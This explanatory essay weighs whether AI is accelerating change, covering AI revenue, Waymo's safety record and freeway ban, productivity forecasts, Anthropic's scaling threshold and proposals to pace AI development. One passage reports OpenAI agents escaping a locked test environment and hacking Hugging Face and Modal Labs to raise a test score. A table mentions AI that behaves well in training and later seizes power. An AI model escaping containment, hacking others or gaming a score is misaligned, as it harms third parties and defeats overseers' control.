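AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in the national statistics. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026. Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, because customers have to pay.

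AI revenue can grow this fast without changing productivity because it started from a small base. If, hypothetically, it were $100 billion a year, it would equal about 0.3% of American output. Growing eightfold a year, it would reach about 2.6% after one year and more than 20% after two. Such growth must either slow soon or become very visible in the economy. Some slowing is likely. Todd notes that Anthropic was partly taking customers from OpenAI, and that there were too few chips for Anthropic to keep tripling every quarter.

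Much of the money comes from programming, one of three fields that AI has changed within months. Volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the source code of old video games from the finished programs. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI agents to do it. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, 2026) reports that one of the community's main websites announced it was closing because AI had broken the social side of the work.

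On one day in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check.

Cyberattacks rose as quickly. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators have not established how many of the attacks involved AI, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw a marked rise in attacks from September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap models.

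A computer can check the result in all three fields. It can compare a reconstructed game with the original, verify a proof line by line, or confirm that an attacker has gained access to a network. AI improves most readily at work of this kind, and users lose little by discarding failed attempts. An attacker, a mathematician or a hobbyist can start using a new model the day it comes out, without replacing machines or buildings, asking a regulator for permission, or persuading a large organisation.

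AI affects output faster in some fields than in others, which fits the split that Cunningham and colleagues expect between narrow and broad capabilities. Examples from the fast fields are therefore a poor guide to the whole economy. A proof is finished once it passes a computer check, while a new material found by computation still has to go through laboratories, pilot plants and factories.

### A driver that needs a car

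Self-driving cars are an example of AI whose spread depends on equipment, permits and public trust as well as capability. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and there is now strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the roads it serves.

The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Self-driving companies must report even trivial bumps, so its researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Human drivers in the same four cities would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer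 in San Francisco, but it did slightly worse than them in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own analysis covers more driving. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Even this distance is too short to prove much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance.

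Waymo's service is large for a robotaxi company but still a tiny share of transport. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, a monthly record. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger. All 271 million miles together are less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo can copy its software at almost no cost, but every additional ride at a busy hour needs another car, a place to charge it and people to clean and repair it.

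On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of its cars had driven into a section of Route 101 closed for construction, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures, but these evidently did not solve the problem.

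Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, although the order applied only to California. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

The cars really did mishandle construction zones, so regulatory caution wasn't the only thing holding them back. But the case also shows that a good average safety record doesn't guarantee permission to operate. A car that enters a closed road endangers the workers there, however rarely it crashes elsewhere. When a person drives into a construction site, the police deal with that one driver, but Waymo's cars all run similar software, so a fault in one is a reason to stop the whole fleet. For the same reason, a successful repair could return every car to the freeway almost at once.

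Public opposition can also stop physical projects even when the technology already works. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centres that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

### What the first year of a compression would look like

Growth at ten times its long-run rate would add about 20 percentage points a year, and most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are far smaller. Yotzov and colleagues list several. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.66% to American total factor productivity over ten years, or less than 0.1 points a year. The executives themselves expect about 0.5 points a year. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity, which would make it one of the most important technologies of the past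 century.

Statisticians could not miss growth of that size, even if they later revised the figures by a percentage point or more. But it would not arrive in the first year. If research became ten times as fast in January, most of the resulting drugs, machines and materials would still be in testing in December. The table gives a rough judgement of how the available measures would behave.

| Measure | Latest evidence | Another year of ordinary adoption | First year of a tenfold compression |
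|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | Higher | Higher |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.4% a year | 2% to 4% | Perhaps still 2% to 4% |
| Revenue of AI companies | Eightfold annual growth in early 2026 | Rapid, but slowing | Rapid until chips run short |
| Price of renting chips | Up 30% in four months in early 2026 | Falls again as better chips arrive | Keeps rising |
| Equipment bought by ordinary firms | Little change | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

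The most familiar measures would look much the same whether AI is about to compress decades of change into years or is a successful but ordinary technology. A survey in which nine in ten executives see no effect is strong evidence that such a compression has not yet reached the economy, but only weak evidence that one is not about to begin. High adoption and rising revenue are equally weak evidence that one is about to begin, since an ordinary successful technology would also produce both.

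Chip prices would be more informative. Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace an office worker who costs $50 an hour, firms would bid the rent up towards $500 an hour as long as chips remained scarce. Prices rose 30% in early 2026, which is tiny by comparison but reversed a long decline of about 30% a year. Even a much larger rise could come entirely from AI companies competing for chips to run their own research, so it would be better evidence of faster AI progress than of faster social change.

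Some companies outside the AI industry would have to buy physical equipment well before AI could raise their output. A pharmaceutical company with ten times as many promising drugs needs more laboratories and trial sites, and a manufacturer with a much better design needs new machines. Baslandze and colleagues looked for such spending in their May 2026 survey. They found that the typical firm adopting AI had added very little capital, whereas earlier general-purpose technologies had led firms to invest heavily.

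## What compressed change would do to safety and institutions

People need time to find the faults in a new technology, pass laws about it and protect themselves against its misuse. If AI research speeds up and this work doesn't, people will be less prepared for each new system. That could happen even if change is much slower than a century's worth in a decade. Even the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic leaves less time to understand one model before the next replaces it.

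### How speed causes harm

Developers usually learn about misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour they did not intend, by watching it happen. Suppose they need four months to find, understand and fix a fault. The fix is ready for the next model if a new one comes out every six months, but if one comes out every three months, the next model is already in use before the fix exists. That model may have the same fault, because the faulty model helped write its code and training data.

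Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could be able to take over the entire internet. That timing is his personal judgement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is also worried, and says in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

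Laws take longer to change than models do. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a law takes two years to pass and another to come into force, a tenfold acceleration would fit thirty years of technical change, at today's pace, into the time before it takes effect. Governments can also act quickly. In 2026 American officials used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). But such orders involve less debate than legislation, so faster change would probably shift power from parliaments and courts to whoever can issue them.

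Acceleration can also turn a small lead into a large one. In the earlier example, successive generations take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the leader's research speed doubles at the end of each. The table adds a rival that follows the same path three months later.

| Months since the start | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
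| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |

A leader's advantage would stay the same under steady exponential growth and shrink if growth slowed. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country or company could use a temporary advantage to seize resources or military control that others could never win back. A state that saw a rival pulling away might also attack while it still could. But copying would narrow the gap, and a leader whose models leak or whose staff move to rivals may never get far ahead.

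Weapons could arrive before defences because defences often require more to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Protection against engineered diseases, by contrast, could require installing germ-killing lights indoors and stockpiling protective equipment.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters if invention speeds up more than installation. Suppose a new type of weapon appears every ten years, and each defence takes ten years to invent and five to install. On average, the world has no defence against 1.5 types of weapon at any time. If weapons and defences are invented ten times faster but installation takes as long as before, a new weapon appears every year and has no defence for six years, so the world is exposed to six at once. If installation also became ten times faster,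 the average would return to 1.5.

### Which problems can wait for AI's help

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems of such a period "grand challenges", meaning developments that could change the course of civilisation depending on how people handle them. An obvious reply is that people need to solve only alignment, because a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and make the other challenges irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them.

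Their test for this reply has two parts. A challenge can't wait if it arises before AI is able to help with it, or if the best chance to deal with it disappears before then. Most of their list fails the test:

| Challenge | Example | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI that behaves well in training and seizes power later | It would come before any AI that people could trust to prevent it |
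| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, drone swarms | Weapons may need less advanced AI than defences |
| Concentration of power | An automated army loyal to one person | Whoever seizes power would also control the later AI |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI that argues persuasively for false claims | It may spread before AI that can counter it |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that ignore safety grow faster | Rules have to exist before the race |
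| Lock-in of values | A regime staffed by AI whose loyalty never changes | It could become permanent |
| Digital minds | Whether AI systems deserve rights | Early laws may set lasting precedents |
| Space | The first arrival claims the resources | The last major treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, and could promise now to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to make that promise. It might also have little reason to keep a promise it had already made, so the agreement would need a means of enforcement from the start.

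MacAskill and Moorhouse think few things can wait. The exceptions include nanotechnology and methods of reshaping people's preferences, which would probably come late. Because their test makes nearly everything urgent, it is a good answer to people who would leave it all to AI, but it gives little help in deciding what to do first. Their most practical suggestions, such as changing the rules that prevent civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models, would help with many challenges at once.

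### What slowing down would cost

Delay would also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI medicine eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, getting it two months later would mean about a million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be justified if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 8,000. Most people who worry about such a catastrophe think the risk is far higher than that, so the harder question is whether a delay would reduce it at all.

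Whether slowing AI development would help depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that now needs study. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show that behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

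AI also speeds up safety research. If it doubled the speed of both safety and capability research, developers would learn as much between one model and the next as they did before. The Anthropic agents described earlier did very well on a safety problem that came with a score. But no score reliably measures whether a very capable system is honest, so research on honesty may speed up less than capability research.

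Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than on slowing AI down. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience works no matter who built the AI. Secure software stops attacks from foreign and open models as well as American ones, while a slowdown protects people only from the companies that take part in it. But resilience has to spread through thousands of organisations, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to change slowly, so by their own account of diffusion, extra time would be useful.

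### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends directly on self-improvement. When the company published the policy in 2023, it promised to stop training a model that reached certain capabilities unless it could be sure the model was safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said such commitments made no sense for one company "if competitors are blazing ahead".

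The newer policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it. The August 2026 risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version. Brinsa says Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. On 5 November METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

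Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The distinction is defensible because nobody can measure AI's own contribution precisely enough to say on which day it passes 2. METR's central figures put it slightly below 2, but with a wide margin of error.

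Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies on risk reports, outside reviews of them and a roadmap for safety work. The company said its next steps were voluntary. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

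### Calls to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signers included chief executives and chief scientists, and the total later reached 1,224. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but as Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers said competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

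In September, New York legislators asked for more in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. Later that month the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others warned in a white paper that a year's worth of AI advances might one day take weeks. They wanted governments to be able to see how automated AI research had become and to pause it if necessary. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they also listed reasons the explosion might not happen, including limited computing power and diminishing returns.

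The most specific proposal came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

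David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. When Amodei first called for pacing in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all and noted Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

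The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. But the waiting period would mainly delay whichever company has the most capable model, so if Anthropic is ahead, it would give up more than its rivals.

Other critics think Anthropic is racing towards the danger it describes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström sides with those who want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop and raise awareness of the danger, even if nobody else stops. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, a 14-day wait before each one would postpone it by 84 days. Amodei's defence is that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, for example by recruiting people who care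 about them. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Whether a wait of two or three months would matter

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effect of the waiting period. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of a rapid takeoff, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

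| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of them are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months after every new model. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, which is longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement.

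If acceleration is self-sustaining, the wait matters more as the cycles get shorter. In the example with intervals of 12, 6 and 3 months, ten generations take almost 24 months. If all research stopped for two months after each generation, they would take almost 44 months, and no cycle could be shorter than two months. In practice, research would continue during the wait, and a company could avoid the rule by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable. For the estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every upgrade.

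If each round of self-improvement yields less than the last, a new model adds little to research, so keeping it out of the laboratory for two months would slow research only slightly. The century of change that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would start a few months later but proceed at about the same speed.

The rule would restrict the use of a new model for a few months, but only in AI research. Hospitals could still use it, and security teams could spend those months looking for weaknesses in their own systems, if the company gave them access. People who expect society to adapt slowly would consider the delay trivial compared with the decades that adoption takes.
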